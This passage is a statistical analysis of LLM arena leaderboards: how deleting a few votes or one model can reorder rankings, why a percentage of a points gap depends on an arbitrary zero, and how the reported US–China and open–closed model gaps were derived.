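*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a second simulation, with seven models and 2,000 battles, as "sparse" and "disconnected". When all pairs could meet, the fitted ratings put the models in the correct order. When the team restricted which pairs could meet, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order. Their true ratings were 1,200, 1,150, 1,101 and 1,000, so chance could easily swap some of them in a pool with few links between models. The experiment supports the case for more links, but it isn't evidence that Arena's pool has become disconnected.

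In the older log analyzed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2,231 pairs of the 106 unchanging models had met, about 40% of all possible pairs, and each model had met 42 of the others on average. Models from different periods were less well connected. Weighted by votes, the median pair collected its votes over only 2.1 months, so a comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 depends on several generations of opponents in between. Both models can still be scored, and the scores may even have narrow intervals, but they rely on votes cast under different conditions.

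### How Arena counts old votes

Arena gave unequal sampling and retirement as reasons for the weighting it adopted in July 2025, because new models start with few votes and retired models can't get any more.

The weighting corrects for the number of votes but not for their age. If a pair with 200 votes from 2023 counts as much as a pair with 20,000 votes from 2026, each old vote has 100 times the weight of a new one. A retired model therefore keeps its influence on the scores of the opponents it met, even if few or no recent votes involve it. The changelog up to late October 2026 doesn't describe a general discount for older votes.

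Arena has made at least one exception by excluding older votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its specialised leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Applying a cut-off date to every model would make the scores more current, but it would discard many of the votes that link retired models to active ones.

Keeping a few old models in battle would preserve some of those links and show how far results had drifted. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* partly supports this. The study used pairs of unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate from the results of other unchanged models reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the rise was about the same for all models. It would not remove the effect of a change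 in prompts that favours some models over others, and detecting such a change would require new votes on the affected pairs.

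## What happens when one model or a few votes are removed

When Arena retires a model, it keeps the votes already cast on it. Two groups of researchers have tested a more drastic change by deleting models or votes from real logs and refitting the scores. Both used the release of 57,477 battles in which Xing measured misfit. The release covers 64 models, and two versions of GPT-4 are nearly tied for first.

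### Estimating what one vote does

Nobody can try every possible deletion. *Study*, an article from MIT News, reports more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to pick 57 votes out of 57,000. Both groups therefore use influence functions, which estimate how much each score would change if one vote were removed.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed this kind of search for studies in economics. Applied to an arena, it gives every vote a weight of 1 and calculates how fast a chosen result, such as one model's lead over another, changes as each weight falls. The researcher then deletes the votes with the largest effects in the same direction and refits the scores. If the leader changes, deleting those votes is certain to be enough to change it, even though an approximation picked them. If the leader stays the same, a more damaging set may still exist,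 because some votes matter only in combination.

For the Bradley-Terry model, the main part of the estimate is simple. At the best fit, a model's actual wins equal its predicted wins. Suppose we delete a loss in a battle that the model had a chance P of winning. Its predicted wins fall by P while its actual wins stay the same, so its score rises until the two match again:

rise in θ ≈ P / Σ p(1 − p)

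The sum is over the model's battles, and p is its predicted chance of winning each one. This version holds the opponents' scores fixed, while the full calculation lets them change too.

Models in this release average about 1,800 votes each. For a model with that many votes, mostly against equals, deleting a loss in an even match adds about 0.2 points to its score. Deleting a loss to an opponent it had a 90% chance of beating adds about 0.35 points, while deleting a win over that opponent subtracts only 0.04. Such a search therefore tends to find upsets.

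### Removing a whole model

Oyarhoseini and colleagues added up the influence of each model's votes to predict which model's removal would most change the ranking of the others. They then deleted that model and refitted the scores. They repeated this on six other datasets, including MT-Bench, in which experts compared six models on 80 carefully written questions.

| Dataset | Share of votes removed | Others that moved | Largest move, in places | Moves in the top ten | Change in Kendall's tau |
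|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 | 5 | −0.030 |
| Arena, AI judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 | 4 | −0.023 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 14.1% | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.050 |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 23.2% | 5 | 2 | 4 | −0.091 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 30.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Basketball (NBA), 50 teams | 0.5% | 27 | 13 | 6 | −0.053 |
| Men's tennis | 24.1% | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.167 |

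The fifth column seems to count top-ten entries that changed position, although the paper describes it as changes in top-ten membership. The tennis data had at most nine players left after the removal, so nobody could have left the top ten.

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1. On the Arena votes it was 0.970, so 1.5% of pairs switched order, or about 29 of the 1,953 pairs among the 63 remaining models.

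Twenty-eight models can change rank with only 29 switched pairs because a model that moves ten places can push ten others by one place each. With 29 switches, the 28 models moved by at most about two places on average. The broad order stayed the same, although one model's rank changed a great deal.

Some of this movement would occur even if one score per model explained every win rate. Deleting a random 6.2% of votes typically shifts the gap between two models by about a quarter of its standard error, which is enough to swap models with close scores. Oyarhoseini and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removals, so their result doesn't show how much of the movement comes from the scores failing to fit the win rates. In the comparison by Fleisig and colleagues, described earlier, the effects of removing the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than those of any random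 deletion.

### Why well-connected models matter most

Removing a model that has faced many others changes more of the ranking, because its battles affect its opponents' scores directly and also link opponents that rarely faced each other. In the test by Fleisig and colleagues, the most influential model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in about 14,000 battles, compared with 10,000 for the next most frequent model.

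Across their seven datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the number of matches was the best predictor of a competitor's influence. The correlation was only 0.41, so the number of matches accounts for about 17% of the variation. As the table shows, deleting 30% of the MT-Bench votes changed no ranks, while deleting a basketball team with 0.5% of the games changed the ranks of 27 other teams.

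Randomly deleting 0.5% of games would hardly have that effect. The basketball data cover every season of the league, so a team with few games may have been an important link between teams from different eras. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and its measure of such links was a weaker predictor than the number of matches. If the explanation is right, a retired model with few votes could matter for the same reason.

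These are also the most disruptive removals that the search could find. Removing an ordinary model would usually change less.

### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change which model ranked first. Deleting two of the Arena votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough. They also deleted a random 1% of the votes 100 times and counted how often the leader stayed first.

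| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share of total | Leader stays first after a random 1% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 77 of 100 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% | 100 of 100 |
| Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 100 of 100 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 100 of 100 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 100 of 100 |
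| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 100 of 100 |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% | 100 of 100 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.16% | 100 of 100 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 100 of 100 |

The counts of deletions are upper limits, because even smaller sets may exist. Huang and colleagues found sets of 2 deletions for the Arena votes and 18 for WebDev Arena, while a similar search by Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 5 and 179.

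GPT-4-0125-preview lost both of the Arena battles whose removal changed the top-ranked model, each time to a much weaker model. Vicuna-13B beat it on a request to make Python classes installable, although Vicuna's answer was cut off before the end. StripedHyena-Nous-7B beat it on a request for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, although several of StripedHyena's suggestions had little to do with C++. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as a judge, preferred GPT-4's answer both times. The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version was originally first. Since deleting a loss helps the loser, GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second and moved past GPT-4-1106-preview.

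Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher, told MIT News that these voters may have clicked the wrong button or not paid attention, but that nobody can know. The search tends to select upsets, so the votes it finds will often look like mistakes. But some upsets are normal, since a model with a 90% chance of winning each battle should lose about one in ten. Deleting only its losses makes the record less accurate.

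Removing a few results can change a ranking even without careless voting. Basketball games have no voters, yet removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed which team ranked first. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity can arise even if the statistical model is exactly right and the data contain no gross outliers. The sensitivity depends on how large the claimed difference is compared with the variation between individual observations.

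Collecting more votes narrows the confidence interval, but if the win rate stays the same, it doesn't change the share of votes that must be deleted to erase a model's lead. Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 battles against B. Deleting 200 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, produces a tie. If A instead wins 510,000 of a million, its lead grows from two standard errors to twenty, but deleting 20,000 of its wins, still 2% of the votes, produces a tie.

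The same sensitivity makes deliberate manipulation of votes a concern for leaderboards of this kind.

### Why MT-Bench resists

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust than Arena because of its questions and judges. The questions were designed to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, and the 58 human judges were mostly graduate students. Arena visitors can ask for anything, including poems and film recommendations, where the choice between two good answers may be mainly a matter of taste.

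That explanation is plausible, but the pools also differ greatly in size. On average, each model appears in a third of the votes in a pool of six and about 3% in a pool of 64. Changing first place mostly means deleting votes on one or two models, so the same lead looks far more fragile in the larger pool when the deletions are measured as a share of all votes.

As a share of all votes, MT-Bench needed almost 800 times as many deletions as Arena. As a share of the votes on an average model, MT-Bench needed about 8% and Arena about 0.1%, a ratio of roughly 75. MT-Bench is still much more robust, but its small pool accounts for a factor of about ten in the 800-fold gap. The leaders' closest rivals also differed. Claude-v1 was closest to GPT-4 on MT-Bench, while Arena's leader was closest to another version of GPT-4.

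The size of the pool also undermines a rule of thumb from economics that a finding is questionable if deleting less than 1% of the data can overturn it. Huang, Shen and colleagues repeat this rule in their conference slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*. According to Fleisig and colleagues, Arena's text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes and about 300 models. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would appear in 0.67% of them. Deleting all of the leader's wins would then remove less than 1% of the votes, so the rule would make any first place questionable.

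Suppose the leader in such a pool is 10 points ahead and its battles are evenly matched. By the formula above, deleting about 960 of its wins would erase the lead. Those wins are only 0.02% of the log, but the lead is 3.7 standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. So in a large pool, the fact that deleting a tiny percentage of all votes would erase a lead is weak evidence that the leader is in the wrong place. The percentage of the leader's own votes that would have to be deleted, here 2.9%, is more informative.

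Neither group used Arena's current weighting, which could give a single vote on a rarely drawn pair much more influence than it had in these tests.

### Worst-case and random deletion

The search checks whether removing some small set of votes could change the result. It doesn't estimate how likely those votes are to be missing. Deleting votes at random comes closer to measuring that likelihood, and it changed first place in only one of the nine datasets.

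In the tennis data and both versions of MT-Bench, however, the random test could hardly have changed first place, because it removed only 1% of the data, and the search had to remove more than that. For tennis, 1% is two or three matches, and the search needed six.

Deleting 1% is a mild test for the other datasets too, because it typically shifts a lead by a tenth of the lead's standard error. A lead of only 0.3 standard errors would probably survive all 100 trials, although it would be far too small to show which competitor was better.

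Arena's 77 out of 100 is much weaker than it sounds, because we would expect that result if the lead were only about 7% of its standard error, or less than one point. The estimate from the two deleted upsets is similar, at about 0.7 points. If the true gap were that small, a fresh set of votes of the same size would put the other GPT-4 version first nearly half the time. The two models were practically tied, so two votes could reverse them.

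### Requiring separated intervals

Under a stricter test, a reversal counts only if the overtaking model's whole confidence interval ends up above its rival's. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that this takes about 13 times as many changes on average, counting deleted, reversed and added votes. The number of deletions needed rose from 2 to 19 for ranks 22 and 23 on Arena, and from 3 to 342 for ranks 12 and 13 on WebDev Arena. In each dataset they chose the neighbouring pair that was easiest to reverse under this test, so most other pairs should need more changes.

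Nineteen votes out of 57,477 is still very few for a reversal that looks statistically convincing. The interval accounts for random variation in the votes, but these deletions are not random.

Huang and colleagues also tested ranks based on intervals, in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. These ranks are more robust, largely because they already show near-ties as ties. Deleting 29 Arena votes let another model join the group in first place. WebDev Arena had a single leader, and another model shared first place only after 160 votes, or 1.5% of the total, were deleted.

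### First place, the top ten and the broad order

The two-vote result concerns which of two GPT-4 versions ranked first. When Huang and colleagues removed the runner-up from the data, they had to delete 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. When they removed the models in second to fifth place, they had to delete 63. It was therefore considerably safer to say that some version of GPT-4 led than to say which one.

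Even fewer deleted votes were needed to change which models were in the top ten than to change first place. Deleting one vote, a win for Gemini Pro over Mixtral 8x7B, moved Gemini Pro from tenth to eleventh and Mixtral into the top ten. One deletion was also enough to change which models were in the top 20, while the top five required three and the top three required 29. Fewer deletions are needed when the models on either side of the cut-off have close scores.

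The order as a whole is much harder to disturb. Oyarhoseini and colleagues searched for the 30 Arena votes whose deletion would most reduce Kendall's tau, and tau fell only to about 0.994, which corresponds to six switched pairs out of 2,016. Deleting 30 random votes barely changed it. The ranking can therefore separate strong models from weak ones even when it can't determine the order of models ranked close together.

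## What a gap in points means, and what a percentage of it means

Neighbouring ranks are easy to reverse, so a lead in points is more informative than a place on the list. Reports often convert the lead into a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the best American model at 1,503 points and the best Chinese one at 1,464 in March 2026, and gives the 39-point gap as 2.7%. A 39-point lead corresponds to a 55.6% chance of winning a battle. The 2.7% figure doesn't measure anything in the votes, because it depends on where Arena set the zero of its scale.

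### Where the zero comes from

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change any predicted win rate, so the votes can't determine where zero is. Arena calls the conversion to Elo-like numbers "purely cosmetic" in a post on extensions of its method. Huang and colleagues set the reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, to 0 instead of Arena's 1,114, which doesn't change the ranking.

Arena still seems to use Mixtral as its reference model. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes up to July 2025, explains that Mixtral's score is held at 1,114 points each time the leaderboard is recalculated. Arena's changelog lists no new reference model up to 26 October 2026. Mixtral was still on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, ranked 360th of 427. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points on that leaderboard, as it did in March, so Arena probably did not shift the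 whole scale in between.

Comparisons with older scores are less reliable. Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, so Arena's first leaderboards must have had a different zero. That month, LMSYS scored the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1,201, while Stanford HAI, using Arena's historical records with style control, puts its spring 2023 score at 1,322. Style control and a different pool could explain part of the 121-point difference, so it isn't a reliable measure of how far the zero moved.

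### One gap, three percentages

| Zero of the scale | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Gap as a share of the lower score | Chance that the American model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, Mixtral at 1,114 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
| Every score lowered by 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| Mixtral at 0 | 389 | 350 | 39 | 11.1% | 55.6% |

All three rows fit the votes equally well. If Mixtral were set to 0, the 67 models below it on November's list would have negative scores, and a percentage of a negative score makes no sense.

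Temperature in Celsius has the same problem. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is a 100% increase, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, or 36%. Physicists can avoid this by measuring from absolute zero. Arena scores have no equivalent zero, because a Bradley-Terry score can fall without limit.

The percentage also depends on which score is the denominator. Stanford HAI reports scores of 1,503 for the best closed model and 1,454 for the best open one. It gives the closed model's lead as 3.3% in its list of highlights and 3.4% in the main text. Dividing the 49-point gap by the higher score gives 3.3%, and dividing it by the lower score gives 3.4%. The difference is tiny, but neither figure is more correct.

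Percentages also distort trends. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open model by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%. If a closed model with 1,503 points had the same 174-point lead in 2026, the percentage would be 13.1%. The gap would seem to have narrowed, even though the leader would be just as likely to win.

Percentages also make large gaps sound small. Stanford HAI writes that the gap between the two countries stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. To reach 10%, the American model would need to lead by about 137 points, enough to win more than two-thirds of its battles.

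The odds of winning are a ratio that doesn't depend on where the rating scale's zero is set. A 39-point lead means odds of 1.25 to 1, or five wins for every four losses. The higher-rated model wins 25% more often than it loses, but that doesn't make it 25% more capable.

### Scores from separate leaderboards

Scores from separate sets also can't be compared, because each set's zero point is arbitrary. *Polyrating* (2024), which proposes an alternative rating system, points out that adding 40 points to every coding score would fit the votes equally well. A model's scoring higher on a coding leaderboard than on another is therefore no evidence that it is better at coding than at other tasks.

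Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, had 1,527 points on all text prompts and 1,549 on software prompts, which Arena (2026) ranks on a separate list. If Arena fixed Mixtral at 1,114 on both lists, the extra 22 points mean only that Gemini's lead over Mixtral was larger on software prompts. Its lead over the second-place model was smaller on software prompts, at 1 point instead of 7.

Other companies anchor their scales differently. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 points. Its first leader, GPT-5 Chat, had 1,112.6 points. A model with that score on Arena would rank just below Mixtral.

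### Ties, easy prompts and random votes

A gap in points survives any change of zero, but it still isn't a pure measure of ability. Suppose A beats B in 60% of the battles in which voters pick a winner. Without ties, that is a lead of 70 points. If voters call a tie in 40% of all battles, and each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is

0.6 × 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 56%

and its lead shrinks to 42 points. Voters who pick a winner prefer A exactly as often as before.

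Bakshi and colleagues found that 35% of battles between unrelated models in the older Arena log were ties. At that rate, a model with a 39-point lead wins 58.6% of the decided votes. If Arena dropped ties, its lead would be about 60 points.

**Easy prompts shrink gaps in much the same way.** If A wins 60% of the votes on hard prompts, and half of all prompts are so easy that voters split evenly, A's overall win rate is 55% and its lead is 35 points. Scale AI found that on its leaderboard, versions of Claude that reason at length before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but visitors submitted too few of these for the advantage to show in the overall results.

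According to its changelog, Arena created a category of expert prompts in November 2025 because these prompts separate models more sharply. They make up only 5.5% of all prompts. A harder category doesn't necessarily widen every gap, though, as Gemini 4 Carbon's 1-point lead on software shows.

Votes that people cast at random pull win rates towards 50%. If a share r of votes is random, then

observed win rate = 50% + (1 − r) × (true win rate − 50%)

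If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, and a 70-point lead becomes 63. Wide gaps shrink by a larger proportion, so a 400-point lead becomes 327. A model that every careful voter preferred would win only 95% of its battles, which corresponds to a 512-point lead. Removing random voters, as Arena began to do in September 2025, should widen gaps without any model getting better.

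Scores also depend on when in a conversation people vote. LMArena lets visitors continue a conversation with a new pair of models after each vote. About 70% of the votes it examined in 2025 were the first in their conversation. When it added the later votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose. Gemini models did better in later rounds if the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. The gap between a Gemini model and a Claude model therefore depends partly on how long visitors keep chatting and which models answered them earlier.

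### What style control does to a gap

The 39-point gap comes from a leaderboard with style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which announced the adjustment, lists ranks with and without it:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
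| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus without the adjustment and one place below it with both parts of the adjustment applied. The adjustment can therefore change which of two models ranks higher, as well as the size of the gap between them.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. The unit is probably one standard deviation of the difference between answers. If so, an unusually long answer is worth about 43 points and unusually many lists about 5. Yet some models moved further when LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone than when it adjusted for length alone. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so adjusting for formatting alone also removes some of the effect of length.

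Published scores for the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised for voters, are easy to misread. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* quotes Meta's figure of 1,417 points, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* gives 1,307 with style control.

Maverick lost 110 points but only three places, from second to fifth. In LMArena's Arena-Rank example, the top ten models span only 63 points. If the leading models were packed as closely when Maverick arrived, it would have dropped much further unless its rivals' scores fell too. The other leading models therefore probably lost most of those 110 points as well. A likely cause is that Mixtral, the reference model, stays at 1,114, so if the adjustment narrows the lead of newer models over Mixtral, all their scores must fall. The loss that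 matters is Maverick's loss relative to its rivals, which can't be calculated from its two published scores.

Scale AI's leaderboard also adjusts for loading time, because its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Leaderboards with style control can therefore differ in what they adjust for. With all of Scale AI's adjustments applied, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

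### The uncertainty of a gap

Each score has its own error, so the gap between two scores is less certain than either one. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

standard error of the gap = √(e₁² + e₂²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. In LMArena's Arena-Rank example, an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1,098 points (95% interval 1,082 to 1,114), and ChatGPT-4o has 1,078 (1,071 to 1,085). Their standard errors are 8.1 and 3.5, so the standard error of the gap is 8.8. The 20-point lead therefore has a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 points.

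That interval excludes zero even though the two models' own intervals overlap. Models with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily tied, and the rank spreads that Arena calculates from such overlaps are more conservative than a direct test of the gap.

Stanford HAI gives the 39-point gap without a margin of error. If each of the two scores were accurate to within 6 points, the gap would be 39 points give or take 8.5, and the American model's chance of winning would be between 54.4% and 56.8%. A 5-point gap with the same errors could be anywhere from −3.5 to 13.5 points, so it would be uncertain which model was ahead.

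Scores can also share an error. If a leaderboard measures every interval relative to the reference model, Mixtral, an error in Mixtral's position shifts all the other scores by the same amount and cancels out in the difference between any two of them. The formula above then overstates the uncertainty of the gap.

Sampling error can be much larger in categories with few votes. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning scored 1,503 ± 26 points on expert prompts, based on 562 votes. Another model with an equally wide interval would have to trail it by about 37 points for the gap to exceed sampling error.

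None of these intervals includes the effects of ties, prompts or style. Gemini 2.5 Pro led ChatGPT-4o by 46 points in the Arena-Rank example, with an interval of 37 to 55. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* listed them at 1,451 and 1,440 on the live leaderboard in autumn 2025, a gap of 11 points. The example used a few months of public votes and no style control, whereas the live leaderboard used more votes and applied style control by default. Each model's score also differs by more than 300 points between the example and the live leaderboard, because the example did not fix Mixtral at 1,114, but this does not affect the gap.

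### From points to months

Converting a gap in points into the number of months the Chinese model is behind requires a rate of progress, and that rate depends heavily on the period and the measure. Arena, which has released its full history of scores, reports that the average score of the top five text models rose from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500 in early 2026. Stanford HAI and the November leaderboard give other starting points.

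| Measure | Period | Rise in points | Points a month | Months for 39 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top five | May 2023 to early 2026 | nearly 500 | about 15 | about 3 |
| Top score | May 2023 to March 2026 | 181 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Top American score | February 2025 to March 2026 | 98 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Top score | March to November 2026 | 24 | about 3 | about 13 |

The same 39 points convert to anywhere from three months to more than a year. The first row probably shows the fastest rise because GPT-4 was far ahead of most other models in 2023, so the rest of the top five had a larger gap to close. The rise in 2026 could be slow even if AI progress didn't slow. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat", and once several models answer everyday questions well, further improvements win few extra votes.

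Even with an agreed rate of progress, converting points into time assumes that a point means the same at every date. LMArena writes that fixing Mixtral's score makes scores from different periods comparable. Fixing the score removes the arbitrary constant, but Mixtral's distance from the other models still changes with the share of ties, the prompts and the style adjustment. Looking up when an American model first reached 1,464 would avoid assuming a steady rate of progress, but it would still assume that scores from different dates are comparable.

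## Gaps between countries and labs taken from the leaderboard

The best-known figures for the gap between the United States and China come from Stanford HAI's AI Index. Arena scores individual models rather than countries, so the AI Index takes each figure from the scores of two models. Anything that changes either score can therefore change the gap, as can the choice of which models enter the pool and when.

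### How the AI Index calculates the gap

For each date, the AI Index calculates the difference between the scores of the top American model and the top Chinese model. BOND, an investment firm that reprinted the chart in a slide deck, notes that the chart shows only the top model in any month. The AI Index seems to divide the difference by the lower score to get a percentage, since it reports a 39-point gap as 2.7%, which matches dividing by 1,464, while dividing by 1,503 would give 2.6%.

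Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) put the American lead over China at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which charts the same data, shows the lead falling from 103 points to 23. The 2026 edition of the Stanford report adds earlier and later data. According to Rogelberg's *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (2026), that edition puts GPT-4 above 1,300 points and the best Chinese model below 1,000 in May 2023.

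| Date | Edition | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap | Published percentage | Chance that the American model wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2026 | over 1,300 | under 1,000 | over 300 | – | over 84% |
| January 2024 | 2025 | about 1,215 | about 1,112 | 103 | 9.26% | 64.4% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.70% | 53.3% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 50.7% |
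| March 2026 | 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 55.6% |

The two scores for January 2024 are worked out from the gap and the percentage.

The 2026 edition concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". It has nearly closed since 2023, but by the same edition's figures it grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Stanford HAI also writes that American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025, and that by February 2025 DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems. The only scores it prints for that month put DeepSeek-R1 5 points behind. Sampling error could account for a gap that small, so the scores neither support nor rule out a brief Chinese lead.

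### The gap in late 2026

The Chinese news site IT之家 (IT Home) summarises the leaderboard every week. In early August, *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) listed Alibaba's new Qwen3.8 Max in fifth place, 13 points behind the leader. The gap was 37 points by mid-October, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026), and 39 points in IT之家's November digests.

| Week in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Chance that the American model wins |
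|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen3.8 Max, 1,496 | 13 | 51.9% |
| 12 to 18 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,525 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 37 | 55.3% |
| 9 to 15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 | Kimi K3, 1,487 | 39 | 55.6% |
| 16 to 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 | 55.6% |

The last digest gives a margin of error of 10 points for Gemini 4 Carbon's score, based on 4,262 votes, and 4 points for that of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, based on 44,364 votes. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 39 points, plus or minus 11. The American lead among Arena's voters is therefore real, but its size is known only roughly.

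The gap between the best American and best Chinese models was 39 points in March, 13 in August and 39 again in November. American models that arrived after August, above all Google's, account for 23 of the 26 points by which the gap grew. Among the models already on the list in early August, the best American one in late November was Claude Fable 5 with 1,504 points and the best Chinese one was Kimi K3 with 1,488, a gap of 16. The other 3 points of growth came from revised scores.

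One of those revisions was large. Arena added Qwen3.8 Max to the text leaderboard on 2 August, the last day of the week that the August digest covers, so its 1,496 points were a first published score. By late November, it had 40,248 votes and its score had fallen 12 points to 1,484. Fable 5 lost 5 points over the same period, which suggests that part of Qwen's drop was a wider shift. Luck may explain some of the rest. The AI Index's method uses the highest score in each country, and a new model with few votes is more likely to have the highest score if its first voters happened to favour it.

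### Two editions, one month

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the AI Index report different gaps between US and Chinese models for February 2025. The 2025 edition lists a Google model at 1,385 points and DeepSeek at 1,362, a gap of 23 points. The 2026 edition lists OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400, a gap of 5.

DeepSeek's score rose by 38 points and the best American score by only 20, which changed the gap by 18 points. A general rise in scores would not have changed the gap. Google's best model can't have more than 1,405 points in the later data, or it would still be the American leader. Either it gained at most 20 points, or it is missing from the later data.

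The reasons for these unequal gains are harder to pin down, because several things changed between the two exports:

- The 2026 edition uses scores with style control. The 2025 edition doesn't mention the adjustment and probably used scores without it.
- Arena collected another year of votes, including battles against many newer models.
- Arena changed how it weights battles in July 2025, and began to filter out anomalous voters that September.

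Style control is the most likely reason for the change of leader, since LMSYS found that it could reverse the order of well-known models. The two published pairs of scores aren't enough to measure how much it contributed. That would require refitting the votes up to February 2025 with only style control changed, then doing the same for each of the other changes.

The set of models may also have changed. The 2025 edition shows the top ten of January 2025. The first four are an experimental Gemini model, ChatGPT-4o and two more experimental Gemini models, in that order. None of these four is named on the leaderboard page that Arena published on 22 November 2026, although the other six are. That page doesn't list every ranked model, so the four might still be in the ranking. But if the historical data that Stanford HAI exported in March 2026 lacked Google's experimental models, the best American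 score for February 2025 would be too low and the gap too small.

The disagreement between the editions matters most for the trend. Comparing the 2025 edition's 23 points with the 39 points of March 2026 gives an increase of 16 points, while using the 2026 edition for both dates gives an increase of 34. The second comparison is better because both figures come from one export with one set of rules. Still, the 18-point revision to the earlier gap shows how far a published gap can move with no new model released.

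### One pair of models, two findings

The 2025 edition presents the narrowing gap between the United States and China and the narrowing gap between closed and open-weight models as separate findings. In February 2025, both gaps were 23 points, or 1.70%, and both charts end at scores of 1,385 and 1,362. A third chart, of each lab's best score, shows Google at 1,385 and DeepSeek at 1,362. Both findings therefore almost certainly compare the same closed American model with the same open-weight Chinese model.

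At the start of the series, in January 2024, the best closed model led the best open one by 8.04%, or about 90 points, while the best American model led the best Chinese one by 103 points. The best open model was then slightly better than the best Chinese one. Once DeepSeek led both the open and the Chinese models, a single release changed both gaps.

The overlap between the US–China and closed–open comparisons was still large in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led both, with 1,503 points. The best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, and the best open model, GLM-5, which is also Chinese, had 1,454. The American lead was 39 points and the closed models' lead was 49, because ByteDance's model was not open. Without that model on the leaderboard, the American lead could have been as large as the closed models' lead.

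Yet the 2026 edition says that the 39-point gap between countries has closed and that the 49-point gap between open and closed models has "reopened". The extra 10 points raise the leader's chance of winning a battle by only 1.4 percentage points. The descriptions differ because the comparison between countries starts in 2023, when the gap was very large, while the comparison between open and closed models starts in August 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was only 7 points behind the best closed model.

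The gap between closed and open models was smaller in February 2025 than in August 2024, if the 2026 edition counts R1 as open, as the 2025 edition evidently did. With o1 at 1,405 and R1 at 1,400, the closed lead was at most 5 points. So the gap narrowed to almost nothing twice, each time because one strong open model had just arrived, and widened again when the next closed models came out.

### The difference between two maxima

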